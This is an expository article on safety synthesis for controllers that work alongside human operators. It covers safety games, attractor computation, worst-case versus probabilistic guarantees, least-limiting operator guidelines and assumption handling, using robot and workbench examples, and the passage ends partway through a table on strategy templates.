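# Worst-case and average-case guarantees in safety synthesis: the cost of guarding against every possible operator behaviour

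## Safety as a game against the operator

Safety synthesis is the automatic construction of *controllers* that provably keep a system out of dangerous states. An engineer models the system and marks the states that must never occur, such as a robot arm touching a hand or two trains on one stretch of track. An algorithm then either returns a controller that avoids those states or reports that none exists. Many such systems also include a person, the *operator*, such as a worker who reaches across the bench or a driver who turns the wheel. The controller has to keep the system safe despite the operator's actions, which it cannot choose.

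The usual method treats the operator as an opponent. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) describes the standard set-up as a game between the controller and its environment, which includes people as well as weather and traffic. The environment tries to make the controller fail, and synthesis means finding a strategy that succeeds whatever the environment does. Engineers who use this method do not expect operators to be hostile. They assume hostility because it saves them from having to know anything about people, since a controller that can cope with an enemy can also cope with someone tired or absent-minded. However, *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2015) observes that when the uncertain part of a system is treated as an adversary, often no suitable controller exists.

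Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957, Robert McNaughton recast it in 1965 as a game between a system and its environment, and J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber published the first solution in 1969. In the textbook *Games on Graphs* (2023), Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues trace these games from logic and automata theory into program verification, and note that neighbouring fields such as optimisation and reinforcement learning introduced some of the same models.

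### The rules

A *safety game* has a finite set of states, some of them unsafe. Each state belongs to either the controller or the operator. The owner of the current state picks one of the actions available there, and that action determines the next state. Play continues forever. The controller wins if play never reaches an unsafe state, and otherwise the operator wins. Tumova and Dimarogonas point out that strict turn-taking restricts little, because either player can have a "pass" action that changes nothing.

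A *strategy* is a rule that fixes a player's action after every history of play. A controller strategy is *winning* from a given state if following it from that state keeps play safe whatever the operator does. A winning strategy gives a *worst-case guarantee*, one that holds for every operator behaviour the model allows.

A small game illustrates most of what can go wrong. A robot carries parcels across a single cell of floor, and a worker may step into that cell. If the worker enters while the robot is crossing, they collide.

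| State | Whose turn | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ready: the robot stands at the edge of the cell with a parcel | controller | *wait* (to Waiting) or *cross* (to Crossing) |
| Waiting: the robot has stayed at the edge | worker | *enter* and come out again, or *stay out* (both to Ready) |
| Crossing: the robot is in the cell | worker | *stay out* (the parcel arrives, the robot fetches another, back to Ready) or *enter* (to Collision) |
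| Collision: unsafe | nobody | the game stays here |

### Working backwards from the collision

To find the states from which the controller can win, the algorithm starts at the unsafe states and works backwards, collecting every state from which the operator can force trouble:

A₀ = the unsafe states

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ, plus every operator state with *some* action leading into Aₖ, plus every controller state with *all* its actions leading into Aₖ

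The difference between "some" and "all" reflects the worst-case assumption about the operator. An operator state is lost if even one action leads to a lost state, because the operator may take that action, whereas a controller state is lost only if every action does. The game has finitely many states, so the sets stop growing after at most that many rounds. Computer scientists call the final set the *attractor* of the unsafe states.

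The controller wins from every state outside the attractor, and finding its strategy takes almost no extra computation. According to *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014), the controller need only pick, at each of its own states outside the attractor, an action that leads to another state outside it. Such an action must exist, or the state would belong to the attractor. The operator cannot move play into the attractor either, because any operator state with an action leading into the attractor already belongs to it, so play stays outside forever.

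From a state that joined the attractor in round k, the operator can force an unsafe state within k moves. At its own states, the operator moves to a state that joined earlier, and at the controller's states, every available action leads to such a state. *Reachability and Safety Games under TSO Semantics* (2024) gives the general result that exactly one player wins from each state, and that the winner can choose each move from the current state alone, without remembering earlier moves.

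Safety games can also be solved efficiently. A safety game for the controller is a *reachability game* for the operator, who wants to reach an unsafe state, and an algorithm can solve such games in time proportional to the size of the graph. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook's Cambridge edition, Fijalkow (2026) calls this algorithm the most fundamental result in the book. If worst-case synthesis gives disappointing results, the reason is therefore not a slow basic algorithm, although a realistic model can have an enormous number of states.

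On the parcel robot, the algorithm adds states in only one round. It starts with Collision and adds Crossing, because the worker can choose *enter* there, which leads to Collision. It does not add Ready, because the controller can still wait, or Waiting, because both actions there lead to Ready. The next round adds nothing, so the controller wins from Ready and Waiting. At Ready, only *wait* leads to a state outside the attractor, so the controller's one winning strategy is to wait forever.

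### A useless winner, or none at all

The proof is correct, but the robot delivers nothing, because the engineer asked only for safety and a robot that never enters the cell never collides in it. If the controller must also deliver at least one parcel, no winning strategy exists, because the worker could enter the cell every time the robot tries to cross.

Robots moving through crowds face the same difficulty. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes planning against the worst motion that obstacles could make within assumed bounds. As long as the bounds hold, the method does not need accurate predictions of what people will do, but it is more conservative than planning on a prediction. Among tightly packed pedestrians, it can lead to the *freezing robot problem*, in which the planner rejects every way forward as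 unsafe and the robot stops.

The parcel robot can at least stop. If the game had no *wait* action, as with a heavy truck that cannot brake before the cell, the controller could not win from any state. Crossing would join the attractor as before, Ready would join in the second round because its only remaining action leads to Crossing, and Waiting would join in the third. Tumova and Dimarogonas give the example of a pedestrian who jumps right in front of a car, where the car's software cannot prevent the collision.

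Worst-case synthesis can therefore fail by finding no winning strategy or by finding one that is safe but useless. The first failure is easier to notice because the algorithm reports it. In the second, the algorithm returns a strategy with a valid certificate, and the engineer discovers the problem only by checking how many parcels the robot delivers.

Neither failure is inevitable. Randour works through a game in which a robotic lawnmower must cut the grass again and again, never run out of battery or fuel, and keep its average time per action within ten units. In sunshine it can mow slowly, which takes 10 time units and always succeeds, or fast, which takes 2 but may wake a cat that attacks the mower, and repairs then take 40. The mower can win by mowing slowly when the sun shines and otherwise using whatever battery or fuel is in store, resting when there is none. This strategy keeps the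 grass short and gives up only fast mowing, because an adversary could send the cat every time. On time alone, fast mowing would be quicker on average if the cat attacked less than about once in five attempts.

Another way to make the parcel robot safe is to place a small restriction on the worker. The rule "do not enter during a crossing" removes one action from the model, *enter* at Crossing. Running the algorithm again then gives an attractor that contains only Collision, so the robot may cross on every turn and every crossing is safe. The worker may still walk through the cell whenever the robot is waiting. The rule "never enter the cell" would be just as safe but would forbid more. Finding the rule that forbids least is a separate synthesis problem.

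The guarantee now covers only workers who obey the rule. It still holds for every behaviour the rule allows, without assuming which are likely. The robot that crosses on every turn does not protect a worker who disobeys.

### Every operator, or a stated distribution

People mostly keep rules and sometimes forget them, which suggests putting a number on the forgetting. That changes the form of the guarantee, and it helps to write the two forms out:

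*Worst case:* there is a controller strategy such that, for every operator strategy, no unsafe state ever occurs.

An average-case guarantee means that some controller strategy keeps the system safe with probability at least p if the operator behaves according to the distribution D.

The average-case form replaces "for every operator strategy" with D, a claim about people that somebody has to supply. The worst-case form needs no such claim because it ignores likelihood. In *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) explain that winning means winning against every opponent strategy, so it does not matter how unlikely the opponent is to choose the damaging one. These strategies include those of an opponent who happens to play as if they knew the controller's rule.

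The word "probability" in a guarantee does not by itself make it an average-case one. de Alfaro and colleagues illustrate this with a snowball fight. One player throws at the left or the right window, while the other stands behind one of the two, and both choose at the same moment. No fixed pattern of throws is certain to score, because some opponent always stands at the wrong window. A thrower who tosses a coin each round hits with probability ½ per round, and so scores eventually with probability 1, against every opponent. The probability comes from the thrower's own coin, and the thrower has assumed nothing about the other player's habits. (The trick depends on simultaneous choice. When players take turns and see each other's moves, as in the parcel game, randomised strategies are no more powerful than deterministic ones.)

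Whether a worst-case or an average-case guarantee is right depends on the question. Randour's example is the journey to work. Someone choosing between a car and a yearly train pass should compare average travel times, since these reflect what they will experience over the year. On the morning of an important meeting, the same person should take the option that is certain to arrive on time, even if it is a little slower on most days. Later work tries to secure both a limit that always holds and a good average within that limit.

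The standard model for the average case is the *Markov decision process*, a game with only one player. The controller chooses an action in each state, and fixed probabilities determine everything else, including what the operator does. De Alfaro and colleagues treat it as the special case of a two-player game in which one player never has more than one move available. Replacing the worker's choice at Crossing with fixed probabilities, say 99% for staying out and 1% for entering, turns the parcel game into a Markov decision process. An algorithm can then compute the safest or the most productive strategy in polynomial time, though the reliability of the result depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

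A *stochastic game* keeps both players and adds chance. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in the 1950s, and Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, surveys the software that now analyses it. If the parcel robot has an emergency brake that prevents the collision nine times out of ten, the worker is still free to do anything, but an entry leads to a collision with probability 10%. The guarantee becomes "at most a 10% risk per crossing, whoever the worker is". It requires a probability only for the brake, which is useful because engineers usually have much better data on brakes than on people.

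The method for solving a stochastic game is close to the backward computation for the safety game. Let xₖ(s) be the probability of an unsafe state within k moves of state s, when the controller plays to make it small and the operator to make it large. For unsafe states xₖ is always 1, and for all other states x₀ is 0. After that, with P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′,

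xₖ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′), if s belongs to the controller

xₖ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′), if s belongs to the operator

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Parker gives this scheme, *value iteration*, for a player who wants to reach a goal; here the operator has that role and the unsafe set is the goal. The values converge to the true risk as k grows. When every probability is 0 or 1, the maximum equals 1 exactly if *some* action leads into the set and the minimum equals 1 exactly if *all* of them do, so the formula reproduces the attractor round by round. Chance does make the problem harder in theory. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for stochastic games in general, although Parker reports that value iteration works well in practice.

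### One per cent

If the worker enters during a crossing with probability 1%, independently each time, the robot without the emergency brake has a 99% chance of making any one crossing safely. Over 100 crossings, the chance of no collision is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one. The chance of a collision approaches certainty as the robot keeps working, so an average-case guarantee has to include how long the robot runs. An engineer who wants a 90% chance of no collision can allow at most ten crossings. To be safe for ever with probability 1, the robot must again stand still.

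The 1% itself may describe nobody. Suppose that 95% of workers are careful and enter during 0.1% of crossings, while the other 5% are careless and enter during 18.1%. The average is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 18.1%, which is 1% exactly, so a safety officer who pooled everyone's records would see the same rate as before. The risk over a run of 100 crossings with one worker looks quite different:

| Who works beside the robot | Chance of at least one collision in 100 crossings |
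|---|---|
| A worker who enters 1% of the time | 63% |
| A careful worker (0.1%) | 9.5% |
| A careless worker (18.1%) | almost 100% |
| One worker picked at random from the mixed group | 14% |

The chance of a collision in 100 crossings falls from 63% to 14% because a few people make most of the entries in the mixed group. The expected number of entries per 100 crossings is one in both cases, if counting continues after a collision. A careless worker would make about 18 entries in 100 crossings, but only the first is needed for a collision. If 1,000 workers from the mixed group each made 100 crossings, about 90 of the 950 careful ones would have a collision, along with nearly all of the 50 careless ones.

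The risk also depends on how the factory assigns shifts. If a different worker, picked at random, stood beside the robot at every crossing, the risk over 100 crossings would go back to 63%, even though the workers and their habits were the same. A Markov decision process that gives every crossing an independent 1% risk describes that factory correctly. For a factory where one person stays beside the robot all day, the same model overstates the danger to most workers and badly understates it for the rest.

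A controller could try to learn from repeated crossings which kind of worker it has. After ten crossings without an entry, the probability that the worker is careless falls from 5% to about 0.7%. But if the worker is careless, there is an 86% chance of a collision during those ten crossings.

The 14% risk for the mixed group is an average that no individual worker faces. The risk is 9.5% for some workers and near certainty for the careless ones, so the average depends on how many of each the factory employs. If the robot moves to a night shift where one worker in ten is careless, the average rises to 19% with no change to the controller.

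## The assembly bench: rules that restrict a worker as little as possible

With one robot and one cell of floor, an engineer can find the worker's rule by looking at the table of states. A real workplace has far too many states for that, so Tumova and Dimarogonas set out to compute the rule. They consider games in which the controller has no winning strategy, so safety needs some cooperation from the person. They assume the person wants to avoid accidents as much as the engineer does, but has other plans too and will not follow step-by-step instructions. The engineer can therefore only advise the person what not to do, and should leave as many options open as possible.

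In the example, a worker and a robot at a bench assemble products from pieces of types A, B and C. The worker can attach an A to a B, or to a B that already carries a C. The robot can attach a C to a B, or to a B that already carries an A. The two must never work on the same B at the same time. An engineer can program the robot not to reach for a piece in the worker's hand, but cannot program the worker. The worker therefore gets a guideline not to reach for a piece that the robot is holding.

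A planner that controlled both the worker and the robot could also avoid the clash by having the worker touch only bare B pieces and the robot touch only the ABs that the worker had finished. This is safe too, but it stops the worker from adding an A to a BC, which the guideline allows. The difference is larger for the pedestrian in front of the car. "Never cross the street" and "do not cross when a car is close" both prevent the collision, but the first also stops the pedestrian from ever reaching the other side.

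Tumova and Dimarogonas model the bench as a game by recording whether each piece is on the desk, in the worker's hand or in the robot's grip. The actions are grabbing a piece, dropping it and connecting it to another. A program can generate the transitions from general conditions, for example that grabbing a piece moves it into the hand of whoever grabbed it, so nobody has to write them out one by one.

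### What counts as a good guideline

A *guideline*, called an *adviser* in the paper, is a function α that assigns to each operator state s a set α(s) of actions the operator should not take in that state. On the bench, α(s) contains "grab this B" whenever the robot holds that B.

If a guideline forbids every action in some state, an obedient operator is stuck there. The definition therefore deletes such states from the game, then repeatedly deletes any state whose actions all lead to deleted states. A guideline is *good* if play can still go on forever after the deletions and the controller has a strategy that keeps play safe against every operator who obeys. This is a worst-case guarantee over a smaller set of operators.

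Many guidelines can be good for the same game, so Tumova and Dimarogonas rank them by their *level of limitation*. For one controller strategy σ, with sⱼ for the state at the operator's j-th turn, they define

γ(σ) = sup over operator strategies that obey α of lim sup (n → ∞) of (1/n) · (|α(s₁)| + |α(s₂)| + … + |α(sₙ)|)

λ(α) = inf over winning controller strategies σ of γ(σ)

The sum counts the forbidden actions that the operator meets in the first n turns, and dividing by n gives the average per turn. This average may keep rising and falling instead of settling, so the formula uses the lim sup, which is the highest level to which the average keeps returning. The supremum is taken over all obedient operators, because the engineer cannot control what the operator does, and gives the number of prohibitions per turn in the worst case. The infimum is then taken over the controller strategies,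 which the engineer can choose, to make this worst case as low as possible.

The number of prohibitions in a guideline does not by itself determine its level. In one of the paper's small games, a guideline with five prohibitions spread over three states has level 1, the same as a guideline with a single prohibition. Four of the five apply only in states to which a winning controller never leads the operator. A third guideline has level 2 because its two prohibitions both apply in a state that the operator visits on every turn.

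The formula counts only the actions that α lists, but deleting a state also removes the operator's actions that lead to it. Read literally, the definition would let an engineer drop the rule "do not reach for the robot's piece", instead forbid everything the worker could do after the clash, and report a level of zero. The formula therefore has to count actions removed by deleting a state as forbidden too.

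### The prohibitions that safety requires

The search for the least-limiting guideline starts with the *nominal guideline*, which contains only the prohibitions that safety requires. Like the ordinary computation for safety games, the algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states:

Losing₀ = the unsafe states

Losingₖ₊₁ = Losingₖ, plus every state, whoever owns it, with *all* its actions leading into Losingₖ

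Once the sets stop growing, the nominal guideline forbids every operator action that leads into the final set.

The only difference from the ordinary computation is at the operator's states, where *some* losing action used to be enough. Here an operator state is lost only if the operator has no other choice. The losing set thus contains the states from which danger is certain even if both sides do their best to avoid it. The two sets can differ a great deal, as they do for the robot that carries parcels across the worker's cell and cannot wait:

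| State | In the ordinary attractor? | In the losing set? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | yes | yes |
| Crossing | yes, the worker may enter | no, the worker may stay out |
| Ready | yes, the robot has to cross | no |
| Waiting | yes, both actions lead to Ready | no |

With a cooperative worker, only the collision itself is beyond rescue, and the nominal guideline consists of one prohibition, *enter* at Crossing.

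If the starting state is in the losing set, no guideline can help. Otherwise the nominal guideline is good, because outside the losing set both players always have an action that stays outside it, and the guideline permits the operator only such actions.

The nominal guideline forbids only the last, fatal step. A worker who follows it fully can still bring the bench into a state where nine of ten actions would be fatal, and the guideline then forbids all nine. A rule that applied earlier might have kept the worker out of that state.

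### An extra rule can leave more freedom

Tumova and Dimarogonas give a game where this happens. On the first turn, the operator can go left, middle or right. Left leads to a part of the game where no action is fatal. Middle leads to disaster. Right leads to a part where two of the operator's actions are fatal on every turn, even under the controller's best strategy.

The nominal guideline forbids only the middle. An obedient operator may then go right and face two prohibitions on every later turn. The least-limiting guideline forbids both the middle and the right, and the operator then never faces another prohibition.

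| | Nominal guideline, operator goes right | Least-limiting guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden on the first turn | 1 | 2 |
| Forbidden on each later turn | 2 | 0 |
| Total after 2 turns | 3 | 2 |
| Total after 100 turns | 199 | 2 |
| Average over n turns | (2n − 1)/n, which tends to 2 | 2/n, which tends to 0 |

Of the two prohibitions on the first turn, "Do not go to the middle" belongs to the nominal guideline, and Tumova and Dimarogonas call it *hard* advice. "Do not go right" is *soft* advice. Ignoring it endangers nobody but leaves the operator less freedom later.

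The controller starts with the least-limiting guideline and its matching strategy, and keeps both as long as the operator obeys. If the operator ignores soft advice, the controller switches to another guideline and its matching strategy. The new guideline is the least-limiting of those remaining that omit the ignored prohibition and add no new ones. In the example, an operator who goes right gets the nominal guideline from then on, with two hard prohibitions per turn. If the operator ignores hard advice, the model has no safe continuation, and the system must stop at once.

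The search itself goes through every guideline that contains all the nominal prohibitions and possibly more. It can confine itself to these *candidates* for the following reason. Take any good guideline and a controller strategy that wins under it. Wherever play can then go, the guideline must already forbid the fatal actions, or an obedient operator could take one. Adding the nominal prohibitions everywhere else changes nothing that the operator ever meets. (The paper's own lemma claims a little more, namely that a good guideline without some nominal prohibition is always at least as limiting as the nominal guideline. That fails when the missing prohibition lies in a branch that another rule has closed, but the search does not need the stronger claim.)

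For each candidate, the algorithm computes the level of limitation by solving a *mean-payoff game*, in which every move has a weight and one player tries to maximise the long-run average weight while the other tries to minimise it. Each controller move has weight −|α(s)|, where s is the operator state it leads to, and each operator move has weight 0. A controller that maximises the average weight therefore minimises the number of prohibitions that the operator meets. Because the operator's moves also count towards the average, the value of the game is minus half the level of limitation, but the factor of one half does not affect which strategy is best. Players of mean-payoff games can play optimally by looking only at the current state, so the algorithm has finitely many controller strategies to consider and always finishes.

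The algorithm may take a very long time, though. Each permitted operator action can be either prohibited or left alone, so the number of candidates can double with each one. Twenty operator states with three permitted actions each give 2⁶⁰ candidates, more than a billion billion, before the algorithm discards those that leave the operator stuck. It must then solve a separate mean-payoff game for each remaining candidate.

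The enumeration looks avoidable. Suppose that the controller chooses which actions to forbid each time the operator's turn comes, and incurs a penalty of one unit for each forbidden action. This makes a single mean-payoff game. An optimal controller strategy depends only on the current state, so it forbids the same actions each time play returns to a state, as a guideline does. With three permitted actions in a state, the controller has seven sets to choose from if it must leave at least one action open. Twenty such states add 140 choices to the game.

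### What the level of limitation leaves out

Because the level is a long-run average, a restriction that applies only once does not affect it. Suppose a pedestrian reaches a fork between a park and a busy street, and the two routes never meet again. On the street a car passes close by on every turn, so "do not cross when a car is close" has level 1. "Do not take the street" forbids one action, only at the fork, so it has level 0. By this measure, closing the whole street restricts the pedestrian least, although Tumova and Dimarogonas introduced guidelines to avoid rules like "never cross". If the pedestrian returns to the fork once in every hundred turns, the level of the second rule rises only to 0.01, a hundredth of the first rule's.

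The measure also counts only the actions the operator is forbidden to take, not those still allowed. In the game with the three opening actions, the quiet part offers the operator one action each turn. Its level is zero because there is nothing left to forbid. A model that gave the operator twenty safe actions and two fatal ones would rate as more limiting. The count also depends on how finely the engineer describes the actions. If the model distinguishes reaching with the left hand from reaching with the right, "do not reach for the robot's piece" becomes two prohibitions and its level doubles.

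On the bench, a robot that never picks up a B is safe beside any worker, so strictly speaking the controller already has a winning strategy and the worker needs no guidelines. The rule about held pieces is needed only if the robot must do its share of the assembly. Tumova and Dimarogonas treat safety alone and leave richer goals to future work. An engineer applying their method to a real bench would first have to add the production target to the model or remove the robot's option of doing nothing.

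A separate difficulty comes from the supremum over operators. Suppose that two guidelines make the same bench safe:

| | Forbids | Worst-case average per turn | Average for the actual worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | one action on every turn | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 2 | three actions in one state, which the worker could enter on every turn but enters on 10% of turns | 3 | 0.3 |

The worst-case column gives each rule's level of limitation, so the algorithm returns rule 1. The actual worker meets more than three times as many prohibitions under rule 1 as under rule 2. Rule 1 would be better for a worker who spends more than a third of all turns in the restricted state.

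Choosing rule 2 does not weaken the safety guarantee, because both rules keep every obedient worker safe however often that worker enters the restricted state. The 10% affects only the estimate of how much the rule restricts the worker. If the true figure is 50%, the worker meets 1.5 prohibitions per turn but is in no more danger. The case for worst-case reasoning is therefore much weaker for restrictiveness than for safety. A factory could watch its workers for a week, use the frequencies it observes to choose among the good guidelines, and keep the worst-case safety guarantee for whichever one it picks.

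If workers sometimes slip, the rule with the better average can also be the safer one in practice. If a worker breaks one in every thousand prohibitions met, and all the prohibitions are hard, then over 1,000 turns the expected number of breaches is 1 under rule 1 and 0.3 under rule 2. The comparison would change if workers forgot rare rules more easily than constant ones, which seems quite possible for a rule that applies on one turn in ten.

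### Assumptions about the environment

Guidelines for people grew out of an older problem in hardware design. A synthesis tool may find that no circuit can meet an engineer's specification, often because the specification allows the circuit's environment to do things the engineer never expected. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) showed how to compute the missing assumption. Given a specification φ that no system can meet, the task is to find an assumption ψ about the environment such that some system can meet "if ψ, then φ". The assumption should restrict only the environment, and as little as possible.

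The problem arises in a hardware design with two inputs, *request* and *cancel*, and one output, *grant*. Every request must eventually lead to a grant, but after a cancel or a grant, the grant signal must stay off for one step. This is impossible if the environment sends *cancel* all the time. Assuming that the environment never sends *cancel* would solve the problem, but the resulting circuit could then ignore the cancel signal. A much weaker assumption also works, namely that after each request there is eventually a step in which the environment does not cancel or the system has already given its grant.

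To handle safety, Chatterjee and colleagues first find the states from which system and environment could succeed by cooperating, then forbid every environment move that leaves this set. For a safety game, these prohibitions are the same as those of the nominal guideline. Tumova and Dimarogonas added the level of limitation, the soft advice that can lower it, and the procedure for an operator who ignores advice. Unlike theirs, the earlier method also covers goals such as "every request eventually gets a grant". For these it computes a second kind of assumption, that the environment will not avoid certain moves forever. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast on all large cases.

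"As little as possible" is hard to define here too. Chatterjee and colleagues count forbidden moves, but they do not always prefer the shortest list. In one of their examples, it is enough to forbid either of two moves, but forbidding only the first leaves just one possible system, which keeps its output off forever. They therefore forbid both, so that the system does not lose freedom in order to give the environment more. Which rules are least restrictive depends on whose freedom one counts, and an engineer at the bench might well prefer to restrict the robot rather than the worker.

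*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) disputes their claim that the smallest assumption of this kind is unique, and ranks one assumption above another if it allows all the same behaviours and more. Under this comparison, closing the street at the fork counts as a restriction because it removes behaviours. The comparison cannot always rank two rules such as rule 1 and rule 2, since each may allow something the other forbids. Chatterjee and colleagues had considered the same comparison and found cases without a single best answer. One of their specifications requires the system either to keep a signal on until a first input arrives or to keep it off until a second input arrives. A promise that the first input will come is enough, and so is a promise that the second will. A promise that at least one of them will come allows more behaviours than either, but it is useless because it does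 not determine whether the system should keep the signal on or off.

### Winning by provoking a breach

A requirement of the form "if the assumption holds, then the system is safe" has a weakness, because an if-then statement is also true when its first part is false. A controller can therefore satisfy the requirement either by keeping the system safe or by making the assumption fail.

A system can meet its specification by forcing its environment to break an assumption. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by training the team well or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. In the paper's formal example, the environment is assumed to keep sending requests forever but never to repeat one before receiving a grant,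 and the system must grant every request in the next step. A system that never grants anything meets this specification, because after sending its first request the environment must either repeat it or stop sending requests, and both break the assumption.

A synthesis algorithm can produce such a system because it searches for any strategy that makes the formula true. In the standard set-up, the formula is false only when the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. A strategy that provokes a breach of the assumption may even be simpler than one that meets the guarantee.

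Chatterjee and colleagues exclude the worst cases by requiring that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. The assumption about requests fails this test, since a system can prevent the environment from satisfying it by withholding grants. Bloem and colleagues consider such a condition rather strong, because it also rules out assumptions that the environment could satisfy with a little help from the system. Other methods change the rules of the synthesis game, for example by requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions. This excludes the bad solution above, unless the specification asks only that every request get a grant *eventually*, since a system that keeps postponing the grant has not yet violated any guarantee when the environment gives up.

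A good guideline offers similar protection because it always leaves an obedient operator a permitted action, so the robot cannot force the worker to break a rule. The robot can still make the rules hard to follow. If it picks up every B within reach and holds on to it, the worker can obey by doing nothing, but a worker with a quota will sooner or later reach for a piece in the gripper. In the model, this counts as the worker's own wrong choice. Minimising the level of limitation helps somewhat, since it favours strategies under which the worker faces fewer prohibitions, but the model does not account for how tempting a forbidden action is.

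### After the breach

Once an assumption has failed, the formula "if the assumption holds, then safety" is true whatever happens next, so the controller may do anything. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, a system that only follows the formula may stop serving planes altogether. A sensible system would make one plane wait, or respond to all of them a little more slowly.

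They set four goals for a synthesised system. It should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, and meet them as well as possible when they fail. It should keep trying where success depends on luck, and it should help the environment satisfy the assumptions. They compared eleven approaches and found none that met all four goals.

Some of these approaches tolerate a definite amount of deviation from the assumptions. A *k-resilient* controller keeps its guarantees through up to k breaches, as long as it then has enough time without another breach to recover. *Robust* synthesis keeps the damage in proportion to the breaches, for instance by keeping the number of steps with a broken guarantee small relative to the number with a broken assumption. This is useful when a guarantee can fail by degrees, as when a plane lands ten minutes late. When a robot arm works near a person's hand, even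 one step with a broken guarantee may be too many.

Another approach is the *best-effort* strategy. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes how such strategies are compared. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment the other succeeds against, and strictly dominates it if it also succeeds against at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates. If the parcel robot has to deliver at least one parcel without a collision, waiting forever fails against every worker, while crossing at once succeeds against any worker who stays out from then on. Waiting forever is therefore not a best-effort strategy, but crossing at once can be. However, the comparison ignores how badly a strategy fails, so delivering nothing counts the same as hitting the worker. For the bench, one would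 at least want to rank safety above delivery.

The hard advice of Tumova and Dimarogonas has none of this tolerance. Once the operator breaks it, harm is unavoidable in the model, and their instruction to stop immediately comes from outside the model. If stopping would prevent the injury, the engineer should have included *stop* among the controller's actions. The state after the worker's reach would then no longer be a losing one, and the hard prohibition on reaching would disappear. An engineer who finds many hard prohibitions in a computed guideline should therefore check whether the model omits the robot's ability to stop.

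### Giving the advice to people

The 2015 paper leaves an implementation and a case study to future work. It does not discuss how the worker should receive the advice.

Tumova returned to the problem with other colleagues in *Follow my Advice* (Schuppe, Torre and colleagues, 2023). They compute the weakest assumptions about the person under which the robot can complete its task, and turn them into advice that the robot gives while working. They model the situation as a stochastic game and solve it with PRISM-games, an existing program for such games. In an online user study, they compared this robot with one that gave more frequent advice, based on stronger assumptions. Participants perceived the robot that gave less advice as safer, more intelligent and more compliant. Its advice also led to fewer violations of the task specification than no communication did.

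The study supports the idea that people prefer fewer rules, and the advice participants received is closer to the average column for rules 1 and 2 than to the worst-case column. Online participants had no robot beside them and no production target, so the study gives little indication of how often a worker would ignore hard advice at the end of a long shift. Schuppe's doctoral thesis, *Assumptions in Synthesis* (2023), describes the safety guarantees as conditional on the person following the advice. It also applies least-limiting guidelines between robots, which exchange only the assumptions they need from one another, so nobody has to build one enormous model of the whole group. Robots are easier to advise because an engineer can program them to obey.

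*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) objects that such approaches commit the robot to a fixed, precomputed strategy and rely on either strict assumptions about the person or advice whose form never changes. A worker who always assembles in the same harmless order would still get the same rules. This is the reason for adapting the advice to what the person does.

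## Shared blocks and a shared kitchen: advice only when the person blocks progress

A person working with a robot can stop it from ever finishing its task without doing anything dangerous. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* studies this problem with a robot arm and a person who take turns placing and removing blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot's task is to produce, again and again, an arrangement in which at least four cells are full and no two full cells share a side. The person has a separate task, such as filling a diagonal, that the robot has no information about.

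Seven arrangements satisfy the robot's task: the four corners with the centre, any four of those five cells, and the four cells in the middle of the sides. A diagonal with one more corner is among them, so both tasks can succeed together. But a person could prevent all seven forever by disturbing the blocks whenever the robot came close, so no robot strategy succeeds against every person.

A planner that controlled both sides would restrict the person needlessly, as it did at the bench. If it chose the four corners, the person would have to give up the diagonal, even though another of the seven arrangements would have allowed it.

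Methods that only prevent accidents do not help either. The robot's task is a *liveness* requirement, which means that something good must keep happening. In linear temporal logic, a standard language for such tasks, it is written □◇(no neighbours ∧ at least four full), where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". If the person and the robot each persist with a different diagonal, they can undo each other's work forever without an accident, so a safety mechanism would never intervene.

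### Keeping the robot's options open

If the robot commits to one arrangement in advance, it cannot benefit when the person happens to be building another. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) presents an earlier method for leaving a controller some choice. Its *multi-strategy* specifies a set of allowed actions in each state, rather than the single action specified by an ordinary strategy. A multi-strategy is *sound* if the system meets its requirement whichever allowed actions the controller picks and whatever the environment does.

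In their example, a robot has to reach the last of four locations in at most five moves on average, and a second robot may get in its way when it moves east. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east first takes 5. A sound multi-strategy can therefore allow both at the start, provided it fixes the later moves. If the way south becomes unavailable while the robot is running, it can go east without computing a new plan.

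To find the most permissive multi-strategy, the engineer sets a penalty for disallowing each action, and the algorithm looks for the smallest total penalty. This resembles the level of limitation at the bench, but here an engineer who splits one action into two can halve the penalty for each. The problem is NP-hard. Dräger and colleagues solve it with mixed-integer linear programming, a general optimisation method that finds more and more permissive answers as it runs, so an engineer short of time can stop it early.

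All this freedom belongs to the controller. The method places no requirements on the environment, so it returns no multi-strategy when the environment can always prevent success.

A list of allowed actions is also too crude for a task that must succeed repeatedly. Suppose the robot must keep carrying parcels across the worker's cell. If the list allows both *wait* and *cross*, the robot may wait forever. If it allows only *cross*, the robot can never wait, even though waiting occasionally would do no harm.

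### Strategy templates

A *strategy template* solves this by adding conditions about the long run. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, build templates from three kinds of constraint, which can apply to a person as well as to a robot:

| Constraint | What it requires | Example for a worker beside the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
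| Unsafe action | never take it | stepping in front of the robot while it crosses |
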